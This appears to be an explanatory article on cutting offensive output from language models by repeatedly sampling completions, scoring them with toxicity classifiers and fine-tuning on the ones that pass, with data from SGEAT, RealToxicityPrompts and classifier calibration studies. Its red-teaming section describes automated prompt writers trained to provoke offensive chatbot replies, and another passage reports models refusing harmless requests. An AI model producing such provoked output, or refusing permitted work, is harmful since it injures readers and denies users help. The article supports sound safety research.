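# Reducing offensive output in language models by repeated generation, scoring and fine-tuning

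## What the loop is and where it came from

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call the resulting text a completion. Some completions are insulting, obscene or hateful, and one way developers make these rarer is to train the model on its own output. The model generates many completions, a classifier scores them for offensiveness, and developers train the model further on the ones that pass. The retrained model then generates the next batch.

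### Why models write offensive text

During pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters so that it predicts a very large body of text, mostly from the web, as accurately as possible. The web contains abuse, so the model learns to predict abuse too. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured toxicity in the training corpus of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. An automated classifier rated 4.3% of the documents as more likely toxic than not, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums when gathering them. The figure for an open replica of the corpus was 2.1%.

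A language model can produce offensive text even when only a few per cent of its training data is offensive. Gehman and colleagues sampled from GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of a model named CTRL without a prompt. In every case, the most offensive of 100 samples scored above 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmless prompts also led to abusive text. Some of the prompts that did so most reliably ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", plausibly because these often precede angry speech on the web.

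Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It raises the probability of texts like the chosen ones and, because probabilities must sum to one, lowers that of other texts. It doesn't delete what the model learned earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites work from 2024 arguing that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. The realistic aim is therefore to make offensive text less frequent.

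### Offensive, toxic, hateful and harmful text

"Offensive" is the broadest of the usual labels. OLID, a widely used 2019 dataset, applies it to profanity, insults, threats and any targeted offence, veiled or direct, according to the annotation rule reprinted in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026). "Toxic" often follows the definition used by Perspective API, Google's comment-scoring service, under which a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for belonging to a group. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) points out that a personal attack can be offensive without involving the target's identity. "Harmful" can overlap with any of these labels, but AI companies also use it for text that helps someone do damage, such as instructions for making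 a weapon, even if the wording is polite.

Choosing a classifier for the loop also means choosing a definition of offensive language, and definitions vary. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six datasets and found many different definitions in use for equivalent concepts. They also repeat the objection that the word "offensive" leaves open who is offended. Under the OLID rule, any profanity makes a post offensive, whereas *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reserves "toxic" for explicit aggression towards others, so a friendly curse would not count. Automated scoring has tended towards the OLID view. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) reports that adding a curse word to sentences with no hateful content was enough for Perspective to rate them as very likely toxic.

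### The loop step by step

In its basic form the loop has six steps:

1. Collect a set of prompts.
2. For each prompt, draw K completions from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Give each completion a score with the scoring classifier. This may be a toxicity classifier, a reward model (a model trained on human preferences between answers) or another language model acting as judge.
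4. Accept the completions that meet a fixed acceptance threshold and discard the others.
5. Fine-tune the model on the accepted completions, each paired with its prompt.
6. Return to step 2 with the fine-tuned model.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a round. The general name for training a model on its own accepted samples is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The following example uses invented completions and scores. The prompt is "The neighbour looked over the fence and", K is 4, and a completion passes if its toxicity score is 0.30 or lower.

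| Completion | Toxicity score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| asked whether we had a ladder to spare. | 0.02 | accepted |
| said the tomatoes were coming along well. | 0.01 | accepted |
| called me an idiot for watering at noon. | 0.78 | rejected |
| said, damn, those are beautiful roses. | 0.55 | rejected |

Two of the four completions pass, an acceptance rate of 50%. Fine-tuning on the accepted completions, about the ladder and the tomatoes, makes mild continuations of this prompt more probable. When the training set covers thousands of prompts, the effect extends to prompts outside it. The two rejected completions are not used in training, so they become less probable only because other texts become more probable. The fourth completion is a compliment that the classifier wrongly marks as offensive (a false positive), and the loop discards it along with the insult.

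A common variant, best-of-K, keeps only the highest-ranked completion for each prompt, in this example the one about tomatoes. Every prompt then contributes one training example, even if all K of its completions were rude. Keeping only completions that score above a threshold guarantees a minimum standard but may leave the hardest prompts with no example.

With a threshold, it is possible to state exactly what a round aims at. Write p(y|x) for the model's probability of completion y given prompt x, and α for the total probability of all completions that would pass, which is the expected acceptance rate. The accepted samples then follow the distribution

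p⁺(y|x) = p(y|x) / α for completions that pass, and 0 for all others.

The distribution p⁺ is the model's own distribution with the rejected text removed and the rest scaled up. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) proves that, of all distributions containing only accepted text, p⁺ is the closest to the original model in KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is −ln α, where α is the acceptance rate. It is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at an acceptance rate of 50%, and 0.05 nats at 95%. In principle, a model that is seldom offensive therefore needs only a small change, though actual fine-tuning uses a finite sample and only approximates p⁺.

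### From filtered web text to the model's own samples

Most later work on detoxification uses measurements from Gehman and colleagues. They took 100,000 sentences from the open replica of GPT-2's corpus, drawn evenly from four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became the prompts, of which about 22,000 were toxic and 77,000 were not. A model writes 25 completions of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and two figures summarise the toxicity scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 completions, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one completion scores 0.5 or more.

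Suppose the highest scores for three prompts are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.85. Expected maximum toxicity is their mean, 0.50. Only one of these scores is at least 0.5, so toxicity probability is one third.

Both metrics are based on the worst of 25 completions, so they are much higher than the rate at which a user would see offensive text. GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of about 2.6% per completion would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48.

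The loop descends directly from an experiment in the same paper. Gehman and colleagues scored the replica corpus for toxicity, kept the least toxic 2% (about 150,000 documents) and trained the smallest GPT-2 on them for three more passes. They trained a second copy on the most toxic documents for comparison.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
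|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further trained on least toxic 2% | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further trained on most toxic documents | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The model's general ability fell only slightly. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 18.04 to 18.57. But for nearly a quarter of harmless prompts, the model still produced at least one toxic completion in 25 tries.

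This baseline already scores text, accepts some of it and fine-tunes on the result, but people on the web, not a model, wrote all the training text. Researchers soon began to use text from the models themselves. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) prompted a model to write toxic text, fine-tuned a copy on that text, and then steered the original away from the tokens that the toxic copy favoured. Quark, another 2022 method, trained on samples of every quality, each labelled with its score band.

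Rejection-sampling fine-tuning developed as a general method outside detoxification. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the underlying idea, drawing samples freely and discarding those that fail a test, to John von Neumann in 1951. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) traces the training side to two earlier methods. In Expert Iteration (2017), a search procedure finds better outputs than the model alone, and the model then trains on them. The Self-Taught Reasoner (2022) applied a similar cycle to reasoning problems. The version in *Beyond Human Data* samples many solutions to mathematics and programming problems, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. With Google's PaLM 2 models, it beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaced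 the correctness check with a reward model and best-of-K selection, and used the cycle to train a chat model to be helpful and harmless.

That last substitution matters for offensive language because a program can check whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, but a toxicity score only estimates how people would react. Success in mathematics shows that the cycle can raise a score, but it doesn't show that the model becomes less offensive to readers.

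### Other families of methods

Developers can also remove offensive documents before pretraining. This leaves less to suppress later, and the effect may be harder to undo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models of 6.9 billion parameters that were made safer during pretraining and still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on biothreat-related text. But a change of policy then requires pretraining again, whereas the loop starts from a finished model.

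They can also leave the model unchanged and intervene at run time, for example with a filter that checks each completion before the user sees it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on the chat characters in Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes classifiers that automatically reject unsafe prompts and replies. Such a filter is easy to update, but it adds work to every request and requires a substitute for each blocked reply. Crude versions achieve little. When Gehman and colleagues barred GPT-2 from using a list of swearwords and slurs, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. A more elaborate run-time method, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state at each token, lowered it to 0.17 but took 14 seconds per completion instead of 0.2. The 0.17 is also based on only 10 completions per prompt, and sampling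 fewer completions by itself lowers a worst-case metric like this one.

Online reinforcement learning is the most similar method. It also samples from the model and scores the samples, but it updates the model continuously and always samples from the latest version. The loop keeps the sampling model fixed for a whole round, and Singh and colleagues stress that separating sampling from training makes it easier to scale to large models. The loop also saves memory. Dong and colleagues note that PPO, the standard algorithm at the time, typically keeps four models loaded at once, while their method loads one at a time. However, online methods can lower the probability of bad samples as well as raise that of good ones, and they never train on samples from an outdated model.

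In a direct comparison from 2026, the simpler approach did better in one setting. Lee and colleagues had reasoning models write their own answers to harmful and benign prompts, adding an instruction to refuse the harmful ones. They filtered the answers with a safety classifier and fine-tuned the models on the remaining answers, in a single round. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this gave better safety scores than GRPO, a common online algorithm, with comparable reasoning and in about one seventh of the time. Commercial models are hundreds of times larger, so the result is weak evidence about which method works better for them.

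### Present use in post-training

Laboratories now mostly combine these methods during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a product. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for physical agents, places rejection-sampling fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning, to turn the first stage's gains into a clean training set for the second. Nie and colleagues draw k replies to each user message, keep the best one only if its reward meets a threshold, and rebuild the dataset for each of the model's 15 new versions. They then apply online reinforcement learning. Their reward model mainly estimates which replies people find engaging, while separate safety data and the run-time classifiers address offensive content.

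Since 2020, the test used in safety work has changed, and insults have become a secondary concern. *STAR-S* (2026) runs the loop over several rounds with a moderation model as its scoring classifier. The classifier keeps a sample if the model refused a harmful request or answered a benign one, so needless refusals fail as well as dangerous answers. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), however, still targets toxic language. The model rewrites its own toxic output, and training uses each original and its rewrite as a contrasting pair instead of discarding the original.

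Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the practice at scale in detail. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. To build the safety data, a model with the company's policy in its prompt writes several candidate answers to each request, with reasoning. A language model acting as judge discards candidates that comply with harmful requests or refuse benign ones. A separate model rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recites the policy, and the developers then fine-tune with the policy removed from the prompt. Between rounds, they search for prompts that make the newly trained model make either mistake and add them to the next dataset.

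Reflection AI also filters its pretraining data and follows the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning improved refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging the safety-trained model with a more capable one later reversed much of both changes. In the company's own conversational test, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Those results come from the whole pipeline, and Reflection AI does not report how much the sampling and judging contributed.

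## Generating the samples: prompts, sampling and diversity

The loop trains a model only on its own samples, so the training set cannot include anything the model did not generate. Developers control the samples through the prompts, the randomness of the sampling and the number of completions per prompt. Poor choices can produce a training set that contains almost no offensive text but still teaches the model little.

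### Temperature and cut-offs

At each step a model computes a number u for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling software turns these numbers into probabilities with the formula

P(token j) = exp(u_j / T) / Σ exp(u_l / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens l and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favours likely tokens even more, and a higher one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. As an illustration, suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1. The rarer token falls to about 0.01 at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.25 at T = 2. Near T = 0 the K completions of a prompt are almost identical, which leaves nothing to select from.

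Developers often exclude unlikely tokens as well. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Temperature and the top-p cutoff affect how offensive the samples are, but the direction of the effect depends on the prompt. *Leashing the Inner Demons* tested this by having GPT-2 Large and CTRL continue 5,000 story prompts. Lower temperatures produced less toxic stories. Raising p made no difference until it reached 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL, which suggests that the toxic tokens were mostly in the least likely 10% or 20% of the distribution. With 5,000 highly toxic prompts, the trends reversed because offensive words were among the most likely continuations.

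Cautious sampling on ordinary prompts yields clean text partly because it avoids the low-probability outputs where offensive text lies. Fine-tuning on these samples also teaches the model to give such outputs even less probability, even if the classifier rejects nothing.

Newer models are also sensitive to temperature. *SafeChain* (2025) tested reasoning models on harmful requests. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, a measure of safety over repeated samples fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k made little difference. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused in some runs and complied in others for 5.1% of harmful requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Such variation complicates safety testing, but the training loop depends on it because selection requires completions that differ. The textbook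 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore recommends a temperature above zero for rejection sampling.

### SGEAT: one round on models of five sizes

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, ran one round of the loop on models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. They called the method Self-Generation Enabled domain-Adaptive Training (SGEAT). Each model generated 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens, at temperature 1 and p = 0.9. The researchers scored the documents with Perspective API, kept the less toxic half, and fine-tuned the model on those 50,000 documents for three epochs (complete passes through the data).

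In the simplest version, the model generated documents without a prompt. The most effective version added a second stage, in which Wang and colleagues took the 25,000 least toxic of these documents and used the first half of each as a prompt. They generated four completions per prompt, 100,000 in total, and again kept the less toxic half.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on filtered web text, following Gehman and colleagues. This corpus held 150,000 documents, three times as many as the generated sets, selected by scoring about 7.5 million. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, toxicity probability over all prompts fell from 59% to 43% with the web text, 38% with unprompted samples and 37% with the two-stage version. Human ratings of a smaller set of completions moved in the same direction. Fine-tuning on comments that people had labelled as non-toxic raised the probability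 to 61%. These comments had an average toxicity score of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the two-stage samples.

The drawback was higher perplexity, which rose from 10.18 to 11.19 with the two-stage samples but only to 10.40 with the web text. Average accuracy on nine language tasks barely changed, from 54.3% to 54.4%. Some rise in perplexity is intended, because the evaluation text includes toxic documents that the model should now predict less well. But perplexity still rose by 0.91 on the least toxic tenth of that text, so most of the increase has another cause.

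Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-generated text to its similarity to what the model would write. The original 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 5.98 on the two-stage samples and 7.93 on the web corpus. Training on the samples therefore adjusts the model on text it is likely to generate. Training the 126-million-parameter model on samples from the larger one reduced its expected maximum toxicity to 0.41, compared with 0.39 when it was trained on its own samples.

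*Retaining by Doing* (2025) later supported part of this case. It compared fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and found that training on a model's own current samples preserves its existing abilities better than training on outside text. SGEAT's task accuracy is consistent with this finding, but its perplexity is not. This is probably because perplexity was measured on text resembling the web corpus, while the self-generated documents lacked the low-probability tokens that sampling with p = 0.9 removes.

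It is less clear how much of SGEAT's improvement came from the classifier, because Wang and colleagues report no model trained on unfiltered samples. *UniDetox* (2025) uses GPT-2 XL to create special detoxifying text and trains other models on it. Its baseline, text sampled directly from GPT-2 XL, also made larger models from other families less toxic. Some of SGEAT's improvement may therefore come from training on generated text, whether or not it is filtered.

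### Why the cleanest samples trained a poor model

Wang and colleagues also varied the prompts while keeping the amount of training data fixed. The results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model show that a cleaner training set does not always produce a cleaner model.

| Prompts used for generation | Samples scored as toxic, before filtering | Average toxicity score, after filtering | Toxicity probability of the trained model |
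|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16% | 0.05 | 38% |
| 25,000 openings of clean samples | 0.44% | 0.03 | 37% |
| The single least toxic opening | 0% | 0.000005 | 52% |
| A sentence announcing kind text | 5.53% | 0.07 | 43% |
| A sentence announcing text without rudeness | 6.60% | 0.07 | 62% |

The least toxic opening produced 100,000 completions with an average toxicity score of 0.0004 before filtering. Yet the model trained on them still had a toxicity probability of 52%, only seven percentage points below the original model's. All the completions followed the same few words, so training changed the model's behaviour much less in other contexts. Samples from 25,000 openings were more toxic but covered far more of what the model might write.

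The distinct-4 scores support this reading. Distinct-4 is the number of different four-word sequences in a corpus divided by the total number, so a value near 1 means little repetition. It was 0.83 for the unprompted samples, close to the 0.85 of the web corpus, but only 0.22 for samples from a handwritten prompt.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, found a similar relation with preference data. They measured prompt diversity using the word sequences in the prompts. The fine-tuned models' scores from a separate reward model rose roughly linearly with this diversity. Because the outcome was a reward model's score, the result concerns helpful and harmless answers in general, not toxicity alone.

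### Prompts that ask for clean text

Prompting a model for inoffensive text can make its output more toxic. One of SGEAT's handwritten prompts, with the statement that the following text "does not contain rude, disrespectful, and unreasonable languages", tripled the share of toxic samples compared with using no prompt. The model trained on the filtered samples was also more toxic than the original, at 62% against 59%.

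Wang and colleagues suggest that completions tend to follow the topic of the prompt, so a sentence about rudeness leads to text about rudeness. This probably explains the extra toxic samples, but it doesn't fully explain the trained model's toxicity. The prompt announcing kind and respectful text also raised the share of toxic samples, to 5.53%, and after filtering, both training sets had the same average score of 0.07. Yet training on one set lowered toxicity probability to 43%, while training on the other raised it. The researchers advise avoiding negation in prompts, but they ran no experiment that isolates its effect.

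The advice applies mainly to models of that kind, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Instructions are now a standard part of sampling from chat models, as in the work of Lee and colleagues and Reflection AI.

### Larger models changed less

All five of SGEAT's original models were about equally toxic. Wang and colleagues attribute the toxicity to the models' shared pretraining corpus, not their size. Size did affect how well the training worked.

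| Parameters | Toxicity probability, original | After filtered web text | After two-stage SGEAT | Rise in perplexity with SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 10% |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 9% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 13% |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 25% |

Self-generated text worked better than web text at every model size, but the largest model improved by 16 percentage points and the smallest by 27. The largest model's performance also declined more, with perplexity rising by a quarter, from 6.27 to 7.86, and average task accuracy falling from 64.6% to 62.6%.

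Wang and colleagues tried two ways of further reducing toxicity in the 530-billion-parameter model. Doubling the training set to 100,000 documents lowered toxicity probability from 43% to 41% and left perplexity almost unchanged at 7.92. Training for five epochs instead of three on the original 50,000 documents lowered toxicity probability to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.63 and task accuracy fell to 58.8%. For this model, generating new samples reduced toxicity with much less loss of general ability than repeating old ones.

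### How many completions per prompt

SGEAT's two-stage version drew four completions per prompt. The textbook mentioned above reports that rejection sampling has been used successfully with 10 to 30 or more per prompt, and that drawing too few makes training biased or noisy.

A larger K matters most on difficult prompts. If each completion has probability α of passing the acceptance threshold, the chance that at least one of K passes is 1 − (1 − α)^K. For example, if only 5% of completions for a prompt pass, four completions give a 19% chance of a usable example, 25 give 72%, and reaching 95% takes 59.

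A fixed K also skews the training set towards easy prompts. Suppose a developer draws 100 completions for each of two prompts, with acceptance rates of 95% and 5%. On average, the first prompt contributes 95 examples and the second only 5, although the model needs to change its behaviour on the second. Best-of-K avoids this imbalance, and a cap on the number of examples per prompt reduces it.

Recent research on reinforcement learning treats sampling as a problem of allocating a limited budget across prompts. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that uniform sampling can waste effort when every response to a prompt earns the same reward. For a pass-or-fail score, the variance is α(1 − α), where α is the share of completions that pass. It is largest when half the completions pass and zero when all or none do. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) therefore samples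 in two stages, first estimating each prompt's variance from a small pilot batch, then giving the rest of the budget to the prompts with the most varied results.

The same logic applies only partly to the loop. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms get no training signal from a prompt if all its completions receive the same reward. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a prompt still contributes training text if all its completions pass, though that text only reinforces what the model already does. If they all fail, the prompt contributes nothing, however important it is.

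*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives such prompts more samples. In one mathematics test, the researchers kept only problems the model had solved once or twice in 16 attempts. The method's advantage over uniform sampling was much larger on this set than on the usual one. No comparable test exists here for offensive language, but the same arithmetic applies when acceptable completions are rare.

With a fixed total number of completions, a larger K means fewer prompts. Song and colleagues tested this tradeoff on human preference data supplemented with responses from two other models. A reward model ranked the responses, and they fine-tuned on the best one for each prompt, which amounts to best-of-K. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.6 with 24,000 prompts and two responses per prompt, and 55.1 with 12,000 prompts and four responses per prompt. The second option scored higher because the best of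 four responses tends to be better than the best of two.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches the opposite recommendation from theory. With n prompts and K completions for each, its bound on sampling error is proportional to 1/√n + 1/√(nK). If the total nK is fixed at B, the second term stays at 1/√B while the first becomes √(K/B), which grows with K. The bound is therefore smallest at K = 1, with as many prompts as possible. If reading a new prompt also takes compute, the best K is the ratio of that compute to the compute for one completion, raised to the power 2/3. For example, if a prompt takes eight times as much compute as a completion, the best K is 4.

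The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of the samples. The theory concerns estimating a model's average reward, for which a new prompt is more informative than another completion of an old one. Song and colleagues were choosing training examples, which requires more than one completion per prompt to choose from. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), based on reinforcement-learning experiments, takes both considerations into account. It recommends devoting a larger share of the computing budget to samples per problem as the budget grows, while keeping the number of problems in each batch above a minimum, which is higher for hard problems.

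### Finding prompts that lead to offensive text

Ordinary prompts rarely elicit the behaviour the loop is meant to correct. Only 2.16% of the unprompted samples from SGEAT's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored as toxic. Removing just those samples would have changed the target distribution by −ln 0.978, or 0.02 nats. SGEAT instead discarded half of all samples, which changed the distribution by 0.69 nats, but most of the discarded text was not toxic.

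Fine-tuning on samples from clean prompts also leaves the hardest cases largely uncorrected. After two-stage SGEAT, toxicity probability fell from 51% to 26% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 90% to 77% on toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the detoxified ones, to produce at least one completion with a toxicity score of 0.9. A random sample of everyday prompts would contain few of these.

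Researchers can pay people to write provocative prompts or have a language model write them. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write them in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, to test a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail. A second copy of Gopher wrote half a million questions to open conversations, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked offensive replies.

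Plain questions drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time, which still produced more than 18,000 offensive replies. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question writer for provoking such replies. The strongest version provoked them over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A training set built from those questions would have the same weakness as SGEAT's single clean prompt. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original question writer kept the questions more varied, but they drew fewer offensive replies.

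Human-written and automated prompts revealed different failures, so using both reveals more failures than using either alone. In the comparison, 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the model's plain questions and at most 19% of its questions after reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies in the automated test, and 37 of them did not appear in the human-written dataset.

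Later methods have focused on keeping automated prompts varied. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, started from a classification of risks with 2,255 specific descriptors. They generated about 128,000 questions, adjusting the sampling as they went to spread them evenly across the categories. Adding the tested model's failures to its safety training made it safer without making it overcautious on harmless requests.

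Three methods from 2025 change the search itself. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains several specialised prompt writers, because a single one tends to cover too few styles and subjects. *Active Attacks* periodically fine-tunes the target model on the prompts found so far. Those prompts then stop being rewarded, so the search has to find different ones. *AutoRed* does not use the seed instructions that many earlier methods started from, which made its prompts more varied in meaning. In 2026, Reflection AI applied the same principle to a commercial model by searching for new failures between rounds.

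Provocative prompts yield fewer acceptable completions. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, GPT-2 Large's completions of highly toxic prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.49, compared with 0.22 for story prompts. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when selecting completions at run time. They generated up to four completions and returned the first non-toxic one or, if all were toxic, the least toxic. This lowered toxicity probability from 51% to 28% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 90% to 78% on toxic prompts, because often all four completions were toxic.

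Drawing more completions for these prompts helps if acceptable ones are merely rare. If the model almost never produces one, developers have to change how it generates them. They can add an instruction during sampling and remove it before fine-tuning, as Reflection AI does, or have the model rewrite its own offensive output, as in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*. Either approach gets the hardest prompts into the training set, but the accepted text no longer comes from the model's ordinary distribution. The result showing that filtered samples are the smallest possible change therefore no longer applies.

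## Scoring the samples: what the classifier measures

The loop can reduce only what the scoring classifier detects. A toxicity classifier's scores depend on who labelled its training data, what question the labellers answered and how the developers combined the labels.

### From annotators' votes to a score

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes each step of building such a classifier. The researchers' work with the Wikimedia Foundation led to Perspective API. They started from 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Only about 1% of a random sample were personal attacks, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks, where the share was 17%. At least ten crowdworkers judged each of about 116,000 comments for personal attacks or harassment. The researchers removed workers who scored below 70% on test questions.

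The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.45. The researchers tried two ways of turning ten votes into a label. If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, the majority label is 1 and the proportional label is 0.7.

The classifier was simple. It broke each comment into short sequences of characters, and a small neural network turned these into a score between 0 and 1. Training minimised the cross-entropy between the label q and the score s:

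−q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s).

For a given q, this expression is smallest when s = q. A classifier trained on proportional labels therefore learns to predict the share of annotators who would object, while one trained on majority labels learns to predict the probability that most would object.

The ideal score for a comment can differ considerably between proportional and majority labels. Suppose each of ten annotators independently has a 70% chance of calling a certain kind of comment an attack. The ideal score is 0.70 with proportional labels but 0.85 with majority labels, because 0.85 is the chance that at least six of the ten call it an attack.

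Training on proportional labels gave better results, even for predicting the majority's verdict. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.959 for the same design trained on majority labels. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. By this measure, the best classifier was about as good as the pooled judgement of three crowdworkers.

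Later classifiers use the same method with more data. Civil Comments, a comment platform that closed in 2017, released 1.8 million comments for research. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten annotators rated each comment, and more than 100 rated some. Each comment's label is the share of its annotators who called it toxic. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with about 102 million parameters, trained on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English. The model reads raw bytes instead of tokens, which makes it harder to evade with misspellings and emoji. Its AUC on English comments was 0.977.

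Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotators could apply the label if either condition held (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). Raters' own identity also had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity, according to research listed by the Perspective API team.

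### Confidence, not severity

A toxicity score of 0.9 means the classifier predicts with high confidence that people would call the text toxic. It does not mean that the text is extremely toxic, or worse than a text that scores 0.6. A crude insult scores high because almost everyone recognises it, while a veiled threat that only some readers understand can score low. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* reports that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7% on Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

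Perspective also scores severe toxicity, insults, threats and other attributes separately, as Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* explains. These scores also estimate how likely a reader is to see the attribute in the text, so a high threat score doesn't mean that the threat is grave.

This limits what the loop can achieve by ranking samples. Best-of-K keeps the completion the classifier rates most likely to be harmless, which may not be the kindest or most useful one. Average scores can also mislead. For example, removing 100 mild insults that each score 0.95 would lower the average more than removing 100 coded racial attacks that each score 0.40, though readers might consider the coded attacks much worse.

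### Whether Perspective's scores are probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often people label texts as toxic. Among texts that score 0.8, for example, people would label 80% as toxic. A high AUC does not show that a classifier is calibrated, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and would not change if every score were halved.

Sources disagree about how to interpret Perspective's scores. Gehman and colleagues treated them as probabilities because Perspective's developers had adjusted them with isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to observed label frequencies without reversing their order. Perspective's documentation, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, equates a score of 0.8 with eight out of ten people perceiving the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated and report that Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective,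 normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. By their account, a score expresses the model's confidence under that assumed even split, not how common toxicity is or how much annotators agree.

Part of the disagreement is about which texts the probability refers to. Suppose a score s is the correct probability in an evenly split dataset, and a share π of the texts in some other collection is toxic. If toxic and harmless texts each keep the same distribution of scores, Bayes' theorem gives

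P(toxic | s) = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

A score of 0.9 corresponds to a 50% probability that a text is toxic when 10% of the texts are toxic, and to about 16% when 2% are. A score can therefore be a correct probability for the calibration data but a large overestimate for the mostly clean samples in a loop.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, compared the scores with human judgements. Five crowdworkers applied Perspective's definition of toxicity to each of about 3,460 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and the majority vote determined the label. The scores were too high on all three platforms. Fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were labelled toxic. The error also varied by platform, and a comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter.

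This is good evidence against treating raw scores as probabilities for social media comments. It also counts against the "eight out of ten people" interpretation, because if half of all readers find a comment toxic, a majority of five readers should find it toxic about half the time. Wu and Resnick estimated that 8% to 13% of comments were toxic, depending on the platform, so the formula above predicts an error in the direction they found.

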